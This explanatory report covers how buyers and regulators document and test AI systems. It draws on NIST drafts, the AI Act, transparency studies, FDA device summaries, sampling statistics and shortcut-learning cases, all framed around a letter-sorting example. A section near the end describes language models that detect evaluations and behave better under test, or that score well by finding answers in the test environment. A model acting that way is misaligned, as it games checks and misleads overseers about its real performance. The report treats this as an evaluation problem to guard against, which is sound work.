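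| What they tested it on | Testing data and its main characteristics | Evaluation Dataset Reference, recommended |
| Whether the result bears on the purpose | Expected accuracy in relation to the purpose, and reasons for the metrics | Evaluation Metrics and Results, recommended; Intended Use Evaluated, required if the document covers tests for several tasks separately |

Intended Use Evaluated is the most useful of these fields for checking a claim about purpose. It links each group of results to the task the testers were assessing the model for. For a general chatbot, it would show that a 95% score was for sorting letters in English, not for translating them.

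But most of the right-hand column is only recommended. The base template for models requires a single field, Identifying Descriptors, and makes both Intended Use and Evaluation optional. The default profile recommends them, but a document without a recommended field still conforms. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise that its document conforms to the NIST profile even if the document gives a brief description of the model, some licence terms and its own version number but omits the model's purpose and any tests. The profile for datasets is stricter. If a dataset has a defined task, the document must describe how the provider assessed the dataset's suitability and what the assessment found.

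Amironesei and Dunietz want templates that work in every context, so the requirements are light. But they let a profile make optional fields required. A group of benefits agencies could write a profile for letter sorting that requires test results, and refuse to buy from any provider that leaves them out.

Another gap is that the templates cover datasets and models but not whole systems, because NIST considers documentation practice for systems less mature. A profile may not fix this gap so easily. In the draft, "model" means only the architecture and parameters. The letter system also includes a scanner, a queue and a cut-off score above which it flags a letter as urgent, and any of these can spoil the result of a good model.

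Public documents can also help attackers. If the provider published the phrases that push a letter over the cut-off, an adviser could add them to every client's letter, and the urgent pile would fill with routine requests. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that evaluation results can be useful to both buyers and malicious users. They advise providers to leave out what is unsuitable for the public, and mention registration and tiered access as ways to distribute documents. Leaving material out mostly works in the letter example, because a tenants' association needs the system's purpose, the share of urgent letters it catches and the results for different groups of writers, none of which would help anyone get a routine letter marked urgent. The phrases can go in the confidential file.

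### What a written record adds to a test

A provider that writes down its claim before testing cannot quietly adjust it afterwards. For example, if a version of the letter system catches 176 of 200 urgent letters, or 88%, it fails the larger office's 95% threshold. If nobody recorded that threshold, the provider can say it was aiming for 85% and present the same result as a success. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand, and a dated record is the simplest way to show an outsider that they did. The record has to exist before testing, so the deadline in Article 11, which falls when the system goes on the market, is too late. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to start documenting at the design stage and revise as they go.

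A record also lets other people repeat or contest the result. A second tester using the same version and letters should get about the same count, and a large difference would show that something in the record is wrong. Critics who accept the count can still dispute what it means. For example, the tenants' association that wants letters about food money treated as urgent could relabel the test letters and calculate recall under its own definition. To do this, it would need to see the letters or find someone with access to do it.

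A record's value as evidence that an AI system works comes from the tests it reports and from the chance that somebody will check them. A complete record isn't enough, because a provider can describe a failing system truthfully and in full, and a complete record can also be false.

Sceptics doubt that anybody will check the documentation. For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, the provider assesses its own system, so an outsider may never open the file unless an authority asks for it. Amironesei and Dunietz note that outsiders may trust a model more merely because they know its provider documented it, even if they never see the document. People may well react this way, but that does not answer the sceptics. Amironesei and Dunietz make a better argument, that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. An engineer who has to sign a test report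 may look twice at the ten letters the system missed.

The draft also recommends describing how the provider checked that the document is accurate, and the equivalent field for datasets suggests recording who reviewed it and when. The deployer can do an easy check of its own if the provider gives it some of the test letters under a confidentiality agreement. The office picks 50 at random, runs them through the installed system and compares the marks with those in the provider's record. If the system always gives the same letter the same mark, all 50 should match, and any mismatch would mean that the record describes a different system or contains a mistake.

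### A minimal record for the letter-sorting system

The larger office, which gets 10,000 letters a month, could fit the essentials on one page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flag urgent letters so that a caseworker sees them within a day |
| Meaning of "urgent" | A payment has stopped, or the writer is about to lose a home |
| Conditions excluded | Pages the scanner cannot read, which a clerk sorts by hand (none in the test month) |
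| Version and settings | Model 2.3, cut-off score 30 |
| Test letters | All 10,000 letters from March, none of which the provider used in training |
| Labels | Two caseworkers read each letter separately, with the payment records open |
| Acceptance thresholds | At least 95% of urgent letters and at most 10% of all letters, set on 2 April |
| Result | 190 of 200 urgent letters caught; 1,000 letters flagged |
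| Known failures | Reference numbers of the ten missed letters |
| Tester and date | Name and signature, 20 April |
| Log | For each letter: reference number, time, version, settings, score and mark |

The test result is unusable unless the record gives both the model version and its settings. Suppose the provider installs the system with its standard cut-off of 60 to reduce the caseworkers' workload. On the March letters, model 2.3 at that cut-off would flag only 400 letters and catch 140 of the urgent ones, or 70%. The tested and installed set-ups both use model 2.3, so if the record omits the cut-off, the office can't tell whether the figure of 190 out of 200 applies to the system on its own computers. It might notice after a month that the system flags 400 letters instead of 1,000, but by then about 60 urgent letters would have gone into the slow queue. A provider could easily omit the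 cut-off while following NIST's templates, because it is not part of the model as the draft defines it.

Other gaps are easier to repair. If the record doesn't say who labelled the letters, the office can ask its caseworkers to label a sample again. If the record doesn't say when the thresholds were set, the result still describes the system, although a sceptic may suspect that the provider chose them after seeing the result so that the system would pass.

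### How much providers disclose

Many models come with no documentation. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) counted 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face, the largest open repository of AI models, in December 2025. About a third of them (753,881) had no README, the file where developers normally put a model card. Many of these were probably experiments not meant for important uses, since the median model had only about ten downloads.

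Large companies have fewer excuses for not documenting their systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an annual study of companies that develop foundation models, the large models on which other firms build products. It scores each company out of 100 on its disclosures about matters such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers prepared reports for another six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

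The companies' average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Their scores fell into three clusters, with the best companies around 75, a middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15 (Stanford University, 2025). IBM scored highest. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release. When a company doesn't disclose its training data, a buyer has trouble finding out whether that data included the test questions.

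The average scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable because the researchers changed their questions for 2025, adding some on data acquisition and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* still attributes part of the fall to companies that now disclose less, and reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. Adding new companies does not affect Meta's own score, though harder questions might explain some of its drop.

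Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that, on questions about how companies made their models, the four that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average about five times as many points as the other nine. Business customers may be getting this information by asking for it, in which case the benefits office has more bargaining power than it may think. But with only four such companies, the practices of one or two could also explain the difference.

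A system's documentation can leave out what a reader needs to judge its purpose. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, had a language model read the documentation of two open source systems, one that ranks job applicants and one that analyses medical scans. The model looked for 44 facts that help determine a system's risk level under the AI Act, and did not find 38 of them for the first system and 39 for the second. These counts overstate the problem, because some of the 44 facts concern prohibited practices that an ordinary developer would have no reason to mention. But when five AI ethics experts judged the scan system's risk level, three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell.

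Medical devices should be a favourable case because a regulator has reviewed each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes manufacturers' summaries of a device's intended use and the evidence for it. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,105 of these summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025. They searched them for terms such as "bias" and "traceability", then checked by hand whether each summary gave real evidence on six principles from an international guideline. They did not count a bare reference to a general usability standard, for instance, as real evidence.

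They analysed 519 summaries in detail. Of these, 128 (24.7%) had no evidence on any of the principles, and none had evidence on all six. Robustness was the principle most often supported by evidence, in 57.6% of summaries. A third reported validation at more than one institution or on some other independent data. Only 43 (8.3%) gave evidence of traceability, such as logging or records of where the data came from, and 18 (3.5%) described a method of explanation. Later summaries were no more likely than earlier ones to cover three or more principles.

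These percentages probably understate the problem, because Salih and colleagues had already excluded the other 586 summaries for containing no relevant evidence. With those included, 714 of 1,105 summaries (65%) had nothing on any principle, and the share with evidence of traceability falls to about 4%.

Even counting what the summaries contain is difficult. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract information from 1,227 FDA summaries and found that test results took up a few sentences in some and several pages in others. By their count, the share of summaries that mention testing at more than one site rose over the years from 20% to more than 50%, a better result than Salih and colleagues found for a similar question. The language model agreed with human readers on this point for 86% of a sample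 of 130 summaries, so its errors could explain some of the difference but probably not all. If manufacturers had to enter the number of test sites in a separate field, researchers could count them without a language model.

Both studies measure what manufacturers publish. A device whose public summary gives little detail may still work well, and the FDA sees more evidence than the public does. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial. They found the trials mainly through links on FDA pages, so they may have missed some, and they point out that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean the regulator did its job badly. A hospital considering one of the other 1,323 devices can ask the manufacturer for its unpublished results, test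 the device on its own patients' records, or rely on the FDA's clearance.

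## Testing the system against its stated purpose

A buyer who finds too little in the published record can test the system, or ask the provider for a test and judge its design. In a test before release, the tester runs the system on cases with known answers and counts the errors to estimate how it will perform on later cases. The benefits office, for example, can use letters it received and answered in March to estimate how many urgent letters the system will miss next month.

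### Planning the test before running it

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set metrics and thresholds before they test. According to Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, the metrics must suit the system's purpose, the thresholds must be "probabilistic", and testing under Article 9(6) must ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose. A probabilistic threshold is presumably one that tolerates some errors, like the larger office's "at least 95% of urgent letters". The Act lets the provider choose the number. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, likewise has teams write down their target values for recall, error rates and response time in the planning phase, before they collect any data.

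NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August 2026, describes a draft method for planning such tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation that follows the method produces a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment that uses "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks's *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) names the method's four stages. For the letter system, they might look like this.

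| Stage | What the benefits office does |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Writes down what it needs to know: will urgent letters reach a caseworker within a day, and can caseworkers keep up? |
| Define and construct | Chooses recall and the share of letters flagged as measures, and prepares a run on old letters and a timed reading exercise |
| Apply and measure | Carries out both and records the counts |
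| Synthesize and interrogate | Works out what the counts imply about next month's post, and lists what the tests left out |

Marks, a risk consultant, likes the draft because it contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. He also reports that NIST warns of Goodhart's law, by which a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a provider that knows the office will test on the March letters can adjust its system until it does well on them. But without a standard list, two offices can both follow the method properly and get results that nobody can compare, and a provider could choose objectives that its system meets easily. A buyer who receives somebody else's TEVV-Athlon should therefore read the first stage before the scores.

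An earlier NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations in more detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces the draft. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and in an automated evaluation a program does the scoring. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective but considers them useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

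According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST advises evaluators to state how they will use a measurement and what capability it is meant to capture. They should record whether a benchmark measures that capability directly or is only a proxy for it, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. NIST thinks automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with stable answers that people can verify, such as deciding whether a letter reports a stopped payment. A benchmark is a poor way to find out whether a caseworker acts on the flag that day, because that depends on people.

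### Choosing the test letters

The test letters should resemble the post that the system will sort. The simplest way to ensure this is to pick them at random from everything the office received over a long period, including faint scans and letters from the week when half the staff were ill. A provider's demonstration set is easier to get, but its letters are probably clearer than those the office receives.

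A random sample contains few letters from small groups. Yorke faced this problem when testing a language model that sorts British parliamentary questions by topic, because some topics made up less than 1% of the questions. Yorke took 60 questions from most topics and all 15 on culture, then weighted the results when estimating how common each topic was. The benefits office could do the same for second-language writers, who send 10% of its urgent letters. Suppose it tests 100 urgent letters from this group and 100 from everyone else, and the system catches 80 of the first hundred and 97 of the second. The plain average is 88.5%, but weighting the groups by their real proportions gives a recall of 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 97%, or 95.3%. The office needs the weighted figure to judge whether the system meets the 95% threshold, and the separate figures to see that the system misses one in five urgent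 letters from second-language writers.

Test letters must also be new to the system, because a model can memorise its training data. The UK framework gives the example of a model that scores 99% on its training data and 85% on held-back data. Holding back individual letters is not always enough, because someone whose payment has stopped may write three times. If the first letter is in the training data and the second is in the test data, the system may recognise the case number. The provider can avoid this by putting all of one person's letters in either the training data or the test data.

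Developers can also leak test data into a system through its settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best performance out of a model. The best-practice document, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. Evaluators try things out by hand on two to five items, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning.

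In its record of the March test, the larger office states that the provider did not use the March letters in training, but not whether the provider used them to choose the cut-off score of 30. The system caught 190 of 200 urgent letters and flagged 1,000 of 10,000 letters, exactly meeting both limits. This could be a coincidence, or an engineer could have adjusted the cut-off until the system just passed. In that case, the system might well fail on new letters. The office can find out whether it would by running the same version at the same cut-off on the April post.

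### How many urgent letters the test needs

Suppose the office wants to show that the system's recall is at least 95%, and the system catches every urgent letter in the test. If its true recall were 95% and the letters were independent, the chance of catching all of *n* urgent letters would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 letters and 0.048 for 59. A perfect score on 59 urgent letters therefore shows a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, because a system with a recall of 95% or less would catch them all less than 5% of the time.

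Finding 59 urgent letters takes much longer than running the system on them. Only 2% of the post is urgent, and someone has to read a letter to know whether it is, so the office has to label about 59 / 0.02 = 2,950 random letters. If two people each read every letter, at a minute per letter, this takes about 98 hours of work. If the batch contains fewer than 59 urgent letters, the office has to draw more.

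If the office allows some misses, it needs more letters. The table uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of misses.

| Misses allowed | Urgent letters needed | Random letters to label, on average | Chance that a system with 98% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 7,650 | 63% |
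| 4 | 181 | 9,050 | 70% |

The last column shows why the shortest test may be a bad choice. A system that catches 98% of urgent letters is good enough, but it would fail the 59-letter test 70% of the time because that test allows no misses. It would fail a test with 153 urgent letters and three allowed misses 37% of the time. A provider that is confident in its system should be willing to run the longer test.

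The office must choose a row before it starts testing. If it can extend the test from 59 letters to 93 after finding one miss, a system with a true recall of only 95% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. The same problem arises if a provider tests many versions and reports the best one. If 20 versions each have a recall of 95% and each is tested on its own 59 letters, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%.

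The March test passed its threshold but would fail this stricter standard, which allows only four misses in 200 urgent letters, because the system missed ten. By a standard calculation, the system's recall on letters of this kind is between about 91% and 98%, again with 95% confidence. At 91%, it would miss 18 urgent letters a month instead of ten.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because the test questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, the system's recall on the March letters was 95%, but the office has only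 an estimate for the rest of the year. Its contract should specify whether the provider has to catch 190 of 200 test letters or show a recall of 95% with a stated level of confidence, since the system meets the first condition but not the second.

Requirements for small groups greatly increase the amount of testing needed. To show a recall of 95% for second-language writers, the office needs 59 urgent letters from them, and the system must catch them all. Only 20 of the 10,000 letters the office receives each month are urgent ones from these writers, so a random sample would have to contain about 29,500 letters, or three months of post. Sampling their letters separately takes much less work if the office has a record of who they are.

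Reading only the letters that the system flagged would save time but reveal no misses, because every missed letter is among the 9,000 that the system left alone. Suppose a clerk reads 900 of these at random and finds no urgent ones. The office can then be 95% confident only that the whole pile contains no more than about 30 misses, so a system that caught 190 urgent letters might still have a recall of 190/220, or 86%. A better shortcut is to use payment records to pull the letters of everyone whose payment had stopped. This yields many urgent letters quickly, but the result doesn't show how well the system catches letters from people who are losing their homes.

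### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The office may tolerate a few missed letters a month, but some failures, such as deleting a letter before anyone has seen it, are too serious to accept even once in a million letters. To show with 95% confidence that the system deletes fewer than one letter in a million this way, the office would need to test it on about 3 million letters and see no deletions. The office receives 120,000 letters a year, so the test would take 25 years of post.

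*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) argues that testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. It considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so an engineer testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would shorten the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

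Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. In one, engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. During one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. In another approach, several teams write the same program and the versions vote. The reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which engineers cannot confirm by experiment when failures are so rare.

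Systems that work slowly but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing for the same requirement. The letter system seems to qualify, since a computer could process 3 million letters in about 83 hours at that speed. However, Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. A program could check for deleted letters automatically, but the office would still need 3 million different letters that resemble its future post. Running the same 120,000 letters 25 times would not be enough, because a fault that depends on a letter's content would appear in the first run or not at all.

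Software may be very reliable even if its makers cannot demonstrate this by running it and counting failures. The office would do better to make the failure harmless. If the scanner saves a copy of every letter in a place that the sorting system cannot change, a clerk can restore a deleted letter in a few minutes. The office then has to check the copying arrangement, which is much simpler software than a language model.

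### Different answers behind the same score

A single run can also hide how much a system's answers depend on chance and on small choices in its set-up. Yorke measured this using 1,200 questions that members of the British Parliament had put to the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already sorted them into 21 policy topics. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort the same questions in eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose. Some left out worked examples, some asked the model to reason before answering, and others gave it the historical period or the questioner's party.

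The eight configurations agreed with the human coders on between 68.2% and 70.3% of questions, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The choice of configuration still affected individual answers, which a buyer comparing only these scores would not see. Of the 1,199 questions with answers from all eight, 291 (24.3%) did not get the same topic every time. For 215 questions, the model matched the human coders in some configurations but not in others. Answers also varied when the set-up stayed the same. In five identical runs, with the setting that controls randomness at zero, 65 questions (5.4%) changed topic at least once, and two runs differed on an average of 2.8% of questions.

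All eight configurations gave the same topic on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen another, so agreement between the configurations did not mean that they were right. The human coders may also be wrong on some of these. Another question, on which the configurations split, asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis, where women were at risk of homelessness. The coders and five configurations put it under law and crime, and the other three put it under social welfare, which is also defensible.

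Yorke then dropped the 291 disputed questions, and the accuracy of the default configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. The cut also removed half of the questions about public lands, so the higher figure is for a different, easier set of questions. Dropping disputed cases is legitimate if a person will handle them in daily use, but the buyer has to count that work. If a quarter of the larger office's letters went back to clerks, the clerks would have to sort 2,500 a month by hand.

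The amount of human review work can depend on details that a buyer would be unlikely to ask about. Yorke simulated a rule that sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever a score taken from the model's output probabilities falls below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers. For 10,000 letters, that would mean reviewing between 90 and 4,100. The rule helped somewhat in the default configuration, where the answers it did not flag were 83.6% accurate. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged almost nothing, and accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 68.7%. The program may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so this result is better evidence about this rule than about reasoning models in general.

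The same five topics were the most common in every configuration, but international affairs overtook government operations in three of them. Whether a difference like this matters depends on how the system is used. Someone who wants a rough idea of what Parliament discusses can ignore it, but a similar difference would matter to the benefits office because each letter concerns a person waiting for an answer.

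Yorke's study covers one model and one task, and its figures may not carry over to newer models. Yorke ran 17 configurations but lost the raw outputs, and enough data survived for only eight. The five identical runs were done about five months after the main experiment, so some of the difference between configurations could come from OpenAI changing the model in the meantime. These problems affect the size of the effect, but they don't explain away the finding that two sets of answers can differ even when their scores are almost equal. Anyone can check this by comparing the answers line by line.

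Other researchers have found the same kind of variation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Its signatories ran each task five times and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They write that NIST's draft presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that is equally accurate but fails on different tasks each time. If the letter system always misses handwritten letters, the office can send those to a clerk, but if it misses a different ten each time, the office can't tell which letters need a second look.

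### What the rules leave to the tester

Yorke also read 37 documents that set out how public bodies should check AI, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions. They include the AI Act, the UK government's AI Playbook and guidance from audit offices. Under both the UK and EU documents, organisations should test systems before use, monitor them, test them again after changes and have people review outputs where the stakes are high. The documents mostly leave the choice of metric, reference answers and pass mark to providers and public bodies. The Playbook calls for objective measures but names none, and the UK testing framework gives an illustrative threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs being acceptable to reviewers.

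The AI Act requires consistent performance but names no statistic for agreement between repeated runs. An international guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times, and the UK testing framework recommends checking similar prompts for inconsistent answers. Neither sets a limit on acceptable disagreement. None of the passages Yorke cites addresses the rise in accuracy that comes from dropping disputed cases. The UK documents stress that public bodies must check their own use of a system, while the EU places substantial testing duties on the provider.

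This freedom makes sense because a pass mark for sorting letters would be useless for reading scans, and the people who know the task are best placed to set one. But a provider could omit all of Yorke's checks from its test report without contradicting any passage that names a specific statistic. Such a report might not satisfy the broader legal duties, and Yorke does not claim that it would. Yorke suggests a short record that lists the tested configuration, the excluded cases, the answers that changed between runs, the errors that all configurations shared and the properties that nobody tested. Nobody has yet tested whether such a record improves decisions, but a buyer can easily ask for one.

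The documentary findings depend on one person's judgement. An AI assistant helped sort the passages and Yorke checked every entry, but no second reader independently coded the passages.

### Whether the test measures the purpose

A stable score on a large random sample is still weak evidence that a system meets its purpose if the test measures something else. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well the makers of language model benchmarks guard against this failure of construct validity. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of primary school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. The claim is that a model can reason mathematically, and a weakness in any of the other three parts weakens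 it.

The researchers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered the same questions about each. Almost all the articles had a weakness in at least one link of the chain.

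| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when articles defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". In 12.3% of articles, all the test items came from data that happened to be available, which can have hidden limits. Bean and colleagues explain that a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on that exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

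The percentages are approximate because judging validity is partly subjective. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also ends with conferences in 2024 and covers academic benchmarks, so a company's private tests may be better or worse. Still, the reviewers found that only about one article in six used statistics to compare its results, and they are very unlikely to have misjudged all the others.

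The benefits office can apply the same questions to a provider's test. If the provider's staff wrote the test letters themselves, many will probably say "I am about to be evicted", whereas a frightened tenant may write "they are coming on Thursday". A high score would then show only that the system recognises clear statements of urgency. The required answer format can also distort the score. If a language model has to answer with the code "U" but writes "this looks urgent", a scoring program will count a miss even though the model classified the letter correctly. Bean and colleagues advise testing the ability to follow a format separately, since 21.1% of the benchmarks demanded a particular output format. If six of ten misses were format errors, the office would know that a small change to the software could fix those six.

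The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic scoring draws testers towards whatever a machine can score easily, and advises them to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Models can also get high scores without doing the task, for example by finding the answers online or in a file left in the test environment. If the test letters had file names such as "urgent_014", a system that reads file names could score 100% without reading the letters. The Network recommends cutting off internet access where the test does not need it and reading the transcripts, particularly of failed or strange runs.

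### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All of these calculations assume that the system treats a test letter like any other letter. A large language model may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Test items often look different from ordinary work, as they may be unusually tidy, use invented names or have one obviously right answer. A model trained on huge amounts of text has probably seen many exams and benchmarks.

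Suppose a letter system built on a general chatbot catches 98% of urgent letters when the input looks like a test and 88% otherwise. In a test with 200 urgent letters it would catch about 196, enough to show a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. In a month of real post with 200 urgent letters, it would miss about 24. A test with 2,000 urgent letters would reduce the sampling error but not the error that comes from the difference between test and use, so it would only estimate the 98% more precisely.

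A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test. The Network advises evaluators to report such remarks with the results and discuss how they may affect validity. If the remarks appear in 5% of transcripts, evaluators cannot conclude that the other 95% are unaffected, because a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. Measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

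How much this matters depends on the system and the claim. A small program trained only to sort letters has had no chance to learn what a test is, although it may still do better on the clean scans in a test set than on the office's own scans. The problem is more serious for general models, and for claims about how a model tends to behave, such as whether it will follow safety rules when nobody is checking. A good test result is weak evidence for such a claim, which is one reason auditors also look for hidden objectives by other means.

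Evaluators can make test conditions more like daily use. The benefits office can mix real letters, with their stamps and stains, into the daily post and process them with the same scanner and software. It can also run the same letters twice, once labelled as a test and once as ordinary post, in random order. If the system catches clearly more of the urgent letters when they are labelled as a test, the office knows that the provider's score overstates how well the system performs in daily use. If the results match, the label made no difference, but the model may still be reacting to some other sign of a test that the office has not noticed.

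## Using explanations to learn why the system succeeds or fails

The March test showed that the letter system caught 190 of 200 urgent letters, but not how it recognised them. Suppose 60 of the 200 came from one postcode, where a landlord was evicting the tenants of an estate. The system caught all 60, largely because it had learned to give letters from that postcode a high score. It caught 130 of the other 140, or 93%. Once the evictions end and only ten of every 200 urgent letters a month come from that postcode, the system will catch about 186 and fall below the office's 95% threshold, even though nobody has changed it.

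A breakdown by postcode would have revealed the difference, but the office would first have needed a reason to look at postcodes instead of handwriting, letter length or many other properties. An explanation of how the system produces its scores can provide that reason.

More test letters from the same months would not help, because they would contain the same evictions. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often share the misleading patterns of the training data, so a model that relies on those patterns still scores well. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes a disease classifier whose training data linked the scanner to the disease. The classifier did well only on test data that kept or strengthened that link.

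### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the team considered them too risky for real patients and used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains this decision.

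Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that lowered their risk.

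A test on held-back patients could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care and a model that scored the asthma patients as low risk was right. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what else in the networks needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received more care and so looked safe to send home.

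Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up separate risk scores for 46 facts about a patient and for ten pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived (0.5 is guessing). Their readable model reached 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, whose results are much harder to read.

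The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed the two new patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the team could not have noticed the chest pain pattern because the old method had learned no rules about chest pain. Reading one model is therefore an uncertain way to learn what another contains, and nobody confirmed the asthma pattern by looking inside the neural networks.

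The graphs also show only correlations. Readers needed medical knowledge to see that the asthma rule was dangerous, and without it they might have accepted the rule as a discovery. Whether the rule is a fault depends on the model's intended purpose. Caruana (2022) later described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

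### The X-ray models and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

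The researchers suspected that the model was partly recognising the hospital. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The model's AUC was much lower within each hospital (0.805 and 0.733) than on their combined images. A separate network, trained to name the source of an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

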